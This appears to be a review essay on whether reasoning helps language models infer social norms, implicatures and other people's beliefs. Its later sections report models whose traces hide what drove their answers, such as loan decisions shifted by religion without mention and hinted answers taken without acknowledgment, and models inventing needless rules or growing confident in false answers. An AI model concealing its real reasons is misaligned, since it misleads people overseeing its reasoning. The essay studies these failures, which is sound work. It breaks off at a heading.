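GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms when told them, so most of its failures came from not identifying them. After watching the group, it scored about half as high as when it was told the norm, while a scripted agent that ignored the norm scored zero. The models could also apply what they learned in new settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3% when the same norm applied in a setting it hadn't seen, such as a library or a bank.

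People can solve these tasks, but the study doesn't show how well a typical person would do. About four people attempted each of 25 norms, and the reported human score of 88% is based only on the best attempt at each.

The models' guesses improved most after the models broke a norm themselves, less after they saw other customers break one, and hardly at all after they saw customers comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another social group. It kept this guess while other customers made 173 such moves without penalty, and dropped it only when it received a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching and their own mistakes.

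How the test presents the evidence may explain part of this difference. The prompt gave the newcomer's own penalties in words, while other customers' penalties appeared as marks in the picture. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps and a few earlier penalties. This limit can't fully explain the mistake about social groups, because any ten steps would have contained about 30 counterexamples.

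Li and colleagues also tested whether models mistake habits for norms. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they gave all the other customers an unrelated shared habit, such as always leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It therefore wasn't merely imitating whatever it saw. But copying the habit did not count as a breach, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model ignored the habit.

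The written guesses contained many rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote down, 43% were additions that the norm didn't imply, such as staying out of certain areas. It still had the highest success rate, probably because needless caution rarely stopped it from finishing its task. In a real group, a newcomer who followed so many imaginary rules might seem stiff or odd even if she never broke a real one.

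Explicit reasoning hasn't clearly solved the identification problem. The models in the café wrote out their reasoning before every move, yet the stronger models' guesses mostly stopped improving after about 50 steps. Training a small model on some of the norms raised its success with similar ones from zero to only 13.7% at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

An older study found that reasoning models were worse than ordinary models at inferring rules from examples. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed eight models short records of games with altered rules and asked them to state the rules. On one altered chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o got 55–65% right, while the reasoning models got less than 25%. However, the study compared different models rather than the same model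 with thinking on and off, and inferring how a chess piece moves involves no social knowledge. The result is a reason not to assume that thinking helps models identify norms, but it is only weak evidence that thinking hurts.

### Acting on what the model has inferred

A model's default manner can interfere with following a local norm. Jacniacki and Bilski used pairs of opposite norms, so that one group might address people by title and another by first name. Models complied 99.3% of the time when the norm was informal address and 64.3% of the time when it was formal. They also did better in groups that expected full answers (91.3%) than in groups that expected brief ones (81.7%). Because models tend to be informal anyway, the high score for informal address is weak evidence that they learned the norm from the group. The lower score for formal address shows how often they fell back on their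 default, but not whether they missed the norm or identified it and failed to follow it.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, used the same conversations to test whether models could infer a user's cultural background and whether they applied it in their answers. In one, a user mentions buying something from the French retailer Fnac and later asks what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The answer should be in Celsius for this user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The researchers also asked the models separately where the user was from. After one clue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly with more clues, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background.

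Models chose the right unit more often when they reasoned before answering, and most of the remaining gap closed when the prompt also instructed them to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, more of their reasoning traces explicitly linked the user's country to the unit. The share rose from 16% to 37% in Gemma 4 E4B. Larger models made the link more often, and Qwen3-VL 32B did so in 97% of its traces.

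The researchers ran the same Gemma and Gemini models with thinking on and off, but for Qwen they had to use separately trained versions.

Units of measurement aren't social norms, and Miao and colleagues chose them because each country has a standard answer. Anyone who has tested models on etiquette should still recognize the failure, in which the model has two relevant pieces of information and doesn't connect them. A reasoning trace gives it room to connect them. Here, one of the pieces was a fact the model had learned reliably in training. When a model has only just inferred a norm from a group chat, thinking would connect its reply to a guess, and that guess may include the star and the sonnet.

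### Prompting for norms and thinking longer

The hint in the group chats added information to the prompt by telling the model that a norm might be present, whereas a test of thinking would turn it on and off with the same prompt. Winiarek and colleagues left thinking at each provider's default setting under all four prompts, so their results don't show what thinking contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally thinks before it answers and presumably did so here, yet it followed the norm in only 36.8% of chats until the prompt included the hint. Thinking apparently didn't lead it to check for a norm.

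In the guided thinking that worked so well for units of measurement, the models thought before answering, and the prompt also told them what to think about. Only the smaller gain from unguided thinking can be attributed to thinking alone.

If developers included the hint in every prompt, models might find norms where there are none. The 38 group chats can't show how often this would happen, because they all have a hidden norm, and a model that always copied the group would do very well. Measuring it would require chats in which the pattern is an accident, such as three busy people in a row happening to answer in one word. Running those chats with and without the hint, and with thinking on and off, would show whether thinking helps a model reject a false pattern or only helps it justify one.

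## When does more thinking make social judgment worse?

Thinking can also change a model's answer from right to wrong. People do worse on some tasks when they deliberate, such as recognizing a face after describing it in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such tasks to look for cases where chain of thought would hurt language models.

### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

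Liu and colleagues took six tasks from psychology and expanded each to at least 100 problems. They then compared models' results with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

| Task | Why deliberation hurts people | Effect of chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | They can sense the pattern but not state it | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
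| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | All six models did worse; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | They look for a simple rule | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true makes them seem compatible | Mixed; GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set |
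| Judging how water will sit in a tilted glass | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | They can't keep all the details in mind | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices |

In the letter task, models saw 15 strings that followed a hidden pattern and had to judge whether a new string followed it too. Chain of thought lowered accuracy in seven of eight models. On a subset of the problems, GPT-4o got 94.0% right answering directly, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which always thinks before answering, got 57.7%. Guessing would have given 50%. These are different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap.

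The task about exceptions is more like manners. The model guessed the labels of ten vehicles, learned after each guess whether it was right, and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, and earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so the model could look up the right label. Answering directly, GPT-4o got everything right by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it averaged only eight out of ten after 15 passes, probably because it kept reasoning from the feature that worked for eight. When models were firmly told in the prompt to match licence plates, they did as well with chain of thought as when answering directly.

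In taarof, the chief executive's tea is an exception of this kind. A model given the exception might still reason its way back to the usual rule of declining the first offer.

Liu and colleagues explain the other three results by differences between people and models. The people in the contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contains a great deal of it, which they can use when they reason. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did best without chain of thought, mostly got somewhat worse with it. In the glass task, people do better when they imagine tilting the glass, but models have no experience of movement that verbal reasoning could displace. And a model choosing an apartment has every detail in its prompt, so it can add up the advantages without remembering them. The researchers admit that their changes to the tasks may also have removed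 whatever causes the harm. For example, people in the original glass experiment drew the water level, while the models chose from four marks.

To check whether their 50 results could be due to chance, the researchers compared them with 378 results from an earlier review of chain of thought. They drew 50 results at random from the review 100,000 times, and no draw had as large an average loss as theirs. Human failures are therefore a useful guide to where models might fail. But predictions based on them were wrong for half of the tasks, the models date from 2024, and none of the tasks involves a social norm.

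### What "some" implies

If a teacher says that some students passed, most listeners conclude that some failed. The sentence would still be true if everyone had passed, but then the teacher would normally have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. "Or" often carries one too, since an offer of soup or salad usually means you can't have both.

Other implicatures depend on the situation. If someone asks a burglar whether he left fingerprints and he replies that he wore gloves, he means no. The word "gloves" doesn't usually mean no, so the listener has to infer that meaning.

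Theories of how people understand implicatures, such as taking "some" to mean "not all", make different predictions about the effect of more thinking. If going beyond the literal meaning takes effort, a model that thinks more should conclude "not all" more often. If listeners instead draw that conclusion automatically and drop it when something counts against it, more thinking gives a model more chances to drop it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only how much it thought. Thinking was either off, limited to a set number of tokens, or allowed to run up to 8,192 tokens. In a typical question, someone says "Some boys play", and the model must decide whether the speaker thinks that other boys don't. "Yes" counts as the pragmatic reading and "no" as the literal one.

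Thinking made 30 of 40 open reasoning models read "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. Four models became less literal, one changed in only one answer format, and five showed no significant change. The table shows how many percentage points thinking added to the pragmatic reading of each word, and to accuracy on one set of indirect answers like the burglar's. GPT-5's thinking can't be switched off entirely, so the table compares high effort with minimal effort for that model.

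| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7 | −22.2 | +10.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

The figures for the Qwen models come from only 26–33 sentences per word, so they are rough. But a test with 300 sentences per word gave similar results, with drops of 55.6 and 52.7 points in Qwen3-32B.

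Thinking doesn't make models take everything literally. Most of the gains on indirect answers in the table are small enough to be chance, but the evidence is better on another set of questions. In one of them, a woman considering a change of job is asked if she wants a new challenge. She says she has been bored at work, and the model has to say what she means. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this set by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested got significantly worse. Qwen3-8B also gained 10.7 points on figurative language.

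### Cutting the trace short

Kou and colleagues tested when the reading changes by cutting a model's own trace after 32 tokens, 128 tokens and so on, and making it answer at each point. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In 67.4% of its traces, the model gave the pragmatic answer at an early cut and the literal one at the end.

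That last figure may exaggerate how often the model changes its answer, because each trace had up to eight early cuts and one pragmatic answer at any of them was enough for the trace to count. The early rise is also missing in Qwen3-32B, whose pragmatic answers became rarer as the trace went on.

In one published trace, the model had to judge whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that all elephants are mammals, and that the sentence is true because "some" only means at least one. It then wrote that the wording might not be the most precise, but when the researchers cut the trace there, it answered that the sentence was a good description. In experiments with people, most adults reject such sentences.

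If the better reading comes early, one remedy is to stop early. For questions about what someone who says "some" or "or" believes, the researchers tried taking the answer after 128 tokens of the reasoning trace. When the pragmatic reading is counted as correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the relevant questions rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, and that of a second model of the same size, built from the same base model, rose from 2.2% to 8.1%. The researchers didn't stop the trace early on questions that call for a literal answer, so accuracy on those didn't change. The remedy is exploratory, and Qwen3-8B still gets about four in five of the relevant questions wrong.

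What the model thinks about may matter more than when it stops. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers began the model's reasoning trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then chose the pragmatic reading of "some" in 44.9% of cases, compared with 1.3% when it thought normally and 39.7% when it didn't think at all. When the trace began with a sentence of the same length about reasoning carefully, the figure was 11.5%. The instruction to match licence plates also helped by directing the model's reasoning to the right thing. The sentence about the speaker's intent did much less for Qwen3-8B, which chose the pragmatic reading in 12.8% of cases with it and 29.5% without thinking.

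### Exceptions and failed predictions

Thinking made both DeepSeek-V4 models read "some" more pragmatically. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's apparent shift in the same direction was a growing tendency to answer "yes". With thinking, it also said "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, and it gave fewer pragmatic answers when they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. When it chose among three options that didn't include "yes" or "no", thinking made it more literal. The DeepSeek-V4 models answered only in the yes-or-no format, so their shift could also come from a tendency to say "yes". Thinking made GPT-5 more literal in both formats.

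Kou and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the main experiments, and several failed. They expected the literal habit to come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. But in OLMo-3 the habit appeared when the developers trained the model on examples of written reasoning, and in Tülu 3 it appeared during preference tuning, which teaches a model which of two answers is better. The researchers also expected words such as "technically" to come just before the change of reading, but this happened in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces in which the reading changed. An overall test that pooled "some" and "or" with other expressions failed because Qwen3-14B's result was flat. Four remedies they had planned in advance didn't meet their criteria.

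The shift is well established, since it appears in many models and in the larger sets of sentences, but its cause is much less clear. The failed predictions are evidence against the simple explanation that training on mathematics teaches models to treat ordinary speech as logic.

### When the literal reading is right

Suppose the teacher has marked only half of the exams when she says that some students passed. She doesn't know about the rest, so a listener shouldn't conclude that anyone failed. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that differ only in whether the speaker has checked everything. A panel of annotators judged "some" misleading in every scenario where she had, and fine in every scenario where she hadn't.

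A good listener should therefore draw the conclusion more often when the speaker knows all the facts. Most of the models hardly made this distinction. One that did, gpt-oss-120b, chose the pragmatic reading 84.0 points more often for fully informed speakers with little thinking, but only 62.5 points more often with a lot. This drop comes from a single model, but it is better evidence of harm than the general shift towards literal readings, because the model became less sensitive to how much the speaker knew, which ought to decide the answer.

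Speakers sometimes cancel their own implicatures. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures, some from recorded conversations, and added a remark that cancels each one. For example, a speaker who says that some places tax something, implying that not all do, might add that they probably all do now. When Kou and colleagues ran the "some" sentences from this collection on Qwen3-8B, thinking lowered its recognition of the implicature from 100% to 65.2% but raised its recognition of the cancellation from 46.4% to 94.2%. However, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 with thinking on recognised implicatures of this type about as well as people did.

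The three-option format asked whether "not all" must be true if the speaker's sentence is true. Strictly speaking, it needn't be, so a literal answer is correct. The researchers used this format to rule out a preference for "yes" or "no", which it does well. But a drop in pragmatic answers to such a question doesn't show that a model would misunderstand a speaker.

Whether a literal reading does harm depends on how it is used. If a colleague reports that some of the software tests failed, it is reasonable for a model to allow for the possibility that all of them did. If a host says that some of the guests are vegetarian, the same caution could lead a model to plan a dinner with no meat, even though the host implied that other guests eat it.

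### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Following a norm depends on knowing what other people expect, so theory of mind is more relevant here than the meaning of "some". *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three tests of theory of mind. HiToM tells stories in which people move an object between containers and leave the room, then asks questions such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the object is. ToMATO asks what the speakers in a conversation believe or feel, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states in short stories.

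Two of the models, from the Qwen3 family, ran with the same weights in both modes:

| Share correct | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM it helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Even where thinking raised the average, it made some right answers wrong. On HiToM's hardest questions, which involve four levels of belief, Qwen3-32B got 49 right only with thinking and 39 right only without it.

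Long thinking seemed to hurt accuracy the most. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on the same test clustered around responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged thinking causes models to fail on complex social problems.

The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) wherever they could, so some of DeepSeek-R1's longest failures may be answers that the limit cut off. The same could be true of o3 if its hidden thinking counted towards the limit. Hard questions also tend to produce both long traces and mistakes, so a link between length and error doesn't show that length caused the error.

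One experiment suggests that a moderate amount of thinking is best. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 70.6% on HiToM. The output limit could explain why this was well above its score with unlimited thinking, but it was also about 15 points above its score with thinking off.

### Working backwards from the options

DeepSeek-R1 often did badly on HiToM because it went through the containers listed as multiple-choice options, looking for a reason to choose one, and lost track of who had seen what. When Gong and colleagues removed the options, its score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. The same change raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on, but lowered it from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off. A HiToM question can have 15 options, so removing them may also have saved tokens.

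People often suggest options when they ask for advice. A visitor to Tehran whose taxi driver has refused her fare might ask whether she should thank him warmly or leave a small tip. A model that looks for the better of the two may never consider that she should insist on paying.

The researchers tried two remedies on open models. One, called Slow-to-Fast, stops the deliberation when the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, then prompts the model to answer. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they start to reconsider. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM, while Qwen3-32B barely changed. On ToMBench, the method made almost no difference to most models, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B got slightly worse.

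Think-to-Match also hides the options until the model has finished thinking, so it has to reach its own conclusion before choosing. This helped on HiToM, where the story determines the right answer, but not on the other two tests. In one ToMBench question, two girls are watching other children play, and the model has to say why one smiles at the other. Without the options, it guessed that they were agreeing to go to the park, which is reasonable but wasn't one of the options. For many social questions, the model can learn from the options what kind of answer the questioner wants.

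### Opposite results with the same models

*Scaling LLMs' Social Reasoning* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used stories from HiToM, along with two other collections, but found that thinking helped a lot. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3, scored 93% on the easier questions, compared with 79% for V3, and 81% on the harder ones, compared with 58%. The two papers differ most at four levels of belief. Hou and colleagues report 75% for R1 and 25% for V3 on the longest stories, while Gong and colleagues report 19.6% for R1 and 60.8% for V3 on stories of all lengths. A reversal this large probably comes from differences in how the two groups ran the test, and the output limit is an obvious possibility.

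Hou and colleagues saw some of the same trouble in R1's traces. The model kept switching between where the object really was and where a character thought it was. On simpler questions this only wasted tokens, but on harder ones it could lead to a wrong answer.

Other work also suggests that thinking doesn't generally make models worse at theory of mind. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models handled small changes to familiar stories better than other models did. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new social ability. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can succeed on several popular theory of mind tests by using shortcuts. On data without the shortcuts, models trained to think before answering did better than models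 trained to answer directly.

### Thinking that leads away from the literal meaning

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that people should find easy but that are designed to elicit a particular mistake from models. Five concern social intent, where a literal answer misses that a remark is a request or sarcastic, as when someone answers "yes" to "Can you pass the salt?" and keeps eating.

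Thinking raised accuracy on these five questions by 26.7 points in GPT-5.4 and by 33.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6. These were the largest gains in any of the 20 categories, and the average gain over all questions was about three points. Thinking lowered accuracy in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions that invite common mistakes about physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word.

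These percentages are based on very few answers. Tang describes ten runs of each question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply only three runs. If so, a gain of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15. The losses in other categories rest on equally few answers, so they could easily be noise. It is more telling that both models improved most on the same category, though that category has only a handful of questions.

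### What separates help from harm

Thinking helped with bored employees and disguised requests, where the literal meaning doesn't answer the question. The model has to connect the remark to the situation, and it can do that in a reasoning trace. "Some students passed" is different because the word "some" itself suggests "not all", at least by default. A model that reasons about what the sentence strictly entails will find that "not all" isn't entailed, and may then discard an inference that most listeners would keep.

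This fits most but not all of the results. "Adequate" usually suggests "not good", and strict checking should remove this default too, but the larger Qwen3 models became slightly more pragmatic about such words with thinking. The strong effect of one sentence about the speaker's intentions also suggests that defaults can survive thinking if the model reasons about what the speaker meant instead of what the sentence entails. Thinking seems to be most harmful when the model checks an answer against the wrong standard.

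A model could wrongly reject many social norms if it judged them by the wrong standard, such as whether they can be justified. For example, a model that would by default advise giving an even sum of money at a Chinese wedding could drop that good advice after looking for a justification in its reasoning trace.

Thinking might improve a model's replies in one language and worsen them in another. When the taxi scene is in English, thinking could help DeepSeek V3 recall taarof. In Persian, the model usually gives the expected reply without thinking, and thinking might lead it to notice that the driver said the ride was free and that nothing in the scene contradicts him.

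Step-by-step reasoning also made answers worse in *SEA-NLI*, where the mistake about Scout uniforms at a Thai ordination looks much like this. The text doesn't rule out Scouts attending in uniform, but a reader who knew Thai customs wouldn't need it to.

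## When does reasoning produce a confident but wrong justification?

A model can give bad advice about manners and support it with an argument that sounds convincing. Suppose a foreigner living in Jakarta throws a birthday party, a guest hands her a wrapped present, and she asks a model what to do with it. Indonesians don't usually open a gift as soon as they receive it, so she should put it aside for later. The model tells her to open it right away. Its reasoning trace might have gone wrong in any of these ways:

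- *An invented norm*: the trace contains the claim that Indonesian hosts open presents at once to show gratitude, and the model bases its advice on that claim.
- *Fitted reasons*: the model was going to recommend opening the present whatever the country. The trace mentions that guests enjoy seeing the host's reaction, but that isn't why the model gave this answer.
- *A false norm from someone else*: the host's message, or a web page the model has read, states that Indonesians open gifts immediately, and the model accepts it.

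The advice is the same in each case, but different changes would correct it. If the model relied on an invented norm, replacing it with the true one should change the answer. If the model chose its answer first and then fitted reasons to it, it might find other reasons for the same answer. If someone else put the false norm in the prompt, deleting it could be enough, provided the model knows the real custom.

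### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

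Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) object that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair they saw. In that case position wasn't the immediate cause, and the shoppers were right to deny it.

Jonathan Haidt made a similar argument about morality in 2001. In his social intuitionist model, as *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises it, moral judgment comes mainly from quick, emotional intuitions, and deliberation mostly justifies them afterwards. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding". Haidt and two colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, without harm to either. Most students condemned this and mentioned birth defects or emotional harm. Many still condemned it after the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both.

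Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that no harm would result. After accounting for people's actual beliefs and standards, they estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

Both disputes matter for research on models, because an explanation can leave out a cause without being false, and a person may still act on a reason that the experimenter thinks she has ruled out.

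### Invented norms and longer thinking

Ye and colleagues found many false claims about culture in models' reasoning traces, and Gekhman and colleagues linked invented facts to wrong answers. Neither study shows whether longer thinking makes this worse.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this on factual questions. They made 14 reasoning models think longer by raising the effort setting or the limit on thinking tokens. With some open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. The models had no search tool, and the prompt told most of them to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

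Longer thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy in most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over six percentage points on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. They often couldn't finish reasoning at the lowest limit, and raising the limit again to 2,048 tokens didn't help.

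False answers often became more common when models thought longer. On SimpleQA, their share of all questions rose by 9 points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini, over 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b, mostly because the models became more willing to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers, 95% were to questions it had declined with less thinking. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers after thinking longer, but in 93% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, it declined to answer instead of getting the question right.

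The rate of false answers is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it reasons for longer and answers 60 but still gets only 20 right, its accuracy across all 100 questions stays at 20%, while its false answers double to 40. Reporting only accuracy would hide this increase.

### How a guess becomes a conviction

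Longer reasoning can turn a guess into a confident wrong answer, as one of gpt-oss-20b's traces shows. With little thinking, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more, it suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then appealed to the man's CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could open, and eventually wrote that it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao, Hooi and Ng call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

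On average, the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared later when counted in tokens. It also came up more often in the longer traces, but they had more room for it. The published trace illustrates confirmation bias well, but nobody tested whether the model would have declined with the invented support removed.

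A reasoning trace about the birthday present could develop in the same way. The model might begin with "Indonesian hosts may open gifts at once", add that Indonesians value warmth, and end up treating the custom as established. The earlier result concerns facts, however, and norms could be more or less prone to this error. Plausible support is easier to find for a norm than for a date, since almost any custom can express warmth or respect. But a model that considers several related customs might find one that contradicts its guess.

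### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also give a mathematical reason why longer thinking can't make up for missing facts. They consider arbitrary facts, where each possible answer is equally likely and no other fact gives a clue. A model that thinks without outside sources can only process what its weights contain, so its answer can't carry more information about the truth than the weights do. It follows that

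chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

where m is the number of possible answers and I is the information that the model has about the right one. If there are 100 possible answers and the model has no information, it must be wrong at least 85% of the time, however long it thinks.

This partly fits the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's, because a pure convention is an arbitrary fact about a group. But the formula isn't useful for a choice between two options, because with m = 2 and no information it gives a minimum error of zero, although a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. The argument rules out deriving purely arbitrary norms, but it doesn't cover the many norms that aren't arbitrary in the required sense.

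### Turning thinking on and making it longer

Switching thinking on is a different change from lengthening it, so these results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that thinking helps models recall facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested both changes. The table shows how switching on a small amount of thinking affected their results on SimpleQA. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal setting, which used no reasoning tokens on average.

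| Model | Right, off | Right, on | False, off | False, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

The first few hundred tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and cut its false answers by about 10 points. Raising the effort from low to high then added about 9 points of false answers. This makes sense if brief thinking brings out most of what the model has stored, leaving little for further thinking to find. Thinking didn't make the Qwen3 models more accurate, probably because they had few of these facts stored, but it did make Qwen3-8B decline about two-thirds of the questions instead of a fifth. With thinking, Gemini 2.5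 Flash declined 30% instead of 58%, so it gave more right answers and more false ones.

Longer thinking helped when GPT-5 mini could look things up. On questions about obscure facts, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more thinking and a search tool, and its false answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by over 10 percentage points.

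If norms behave like facts, a model asked about the birthday present should think briefly and then either answer or look up the custom. No one seems to have tested this by varying how long models think about questions on norms and counting how often they decline to answer.

### Reasons fitted to a decision

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where models make a decision about a person for one reason but give another. They gave seven models pairs of loan, job or university applications that differed in only one attribute, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that attribute as a reason.

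In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It never mentioned religion as a factor. Each decision came with an argument that could seem sensible by itself, but the same debt-to-income ratio was treated as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

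A single pair is weak evidence, because the model might have changed its decision by chance. Over 2,500 applications, however, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. The average effect is small, but someone who read only one trace could not notice it.

### Testing whether a trace gives the real reasons

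Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One way to test this is to ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In a test of social bias, the models also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. Neither model was a reasoning model in the current sense of the term.

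Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) later found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, worded more explicitly. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently more likely to acknowledge the hint.

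The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the prompt contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to disclose the influence of social pressure, the kind of influence most likely to come up in a question about manners. A user who writes "my colleague says I should open it" is much like someone who quotes the professor. Applying the finding to manners is an extrapolation, however, because Young used exam questions, where an expert's opinion isn't part of the answer. Other people's opinions can be good evidence of what a norm is.

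The percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledgment. The table uses a strict standard, with Claude Sonnet 4 classifying whether each trace openly relied on the hint. Under a looser standard that counted any mention of the hint, models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time. The traces evidently mentioned the professor but then often presented the answer as if it rested on other grounds.

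People who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword check, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero.

### When an omission is not a lie

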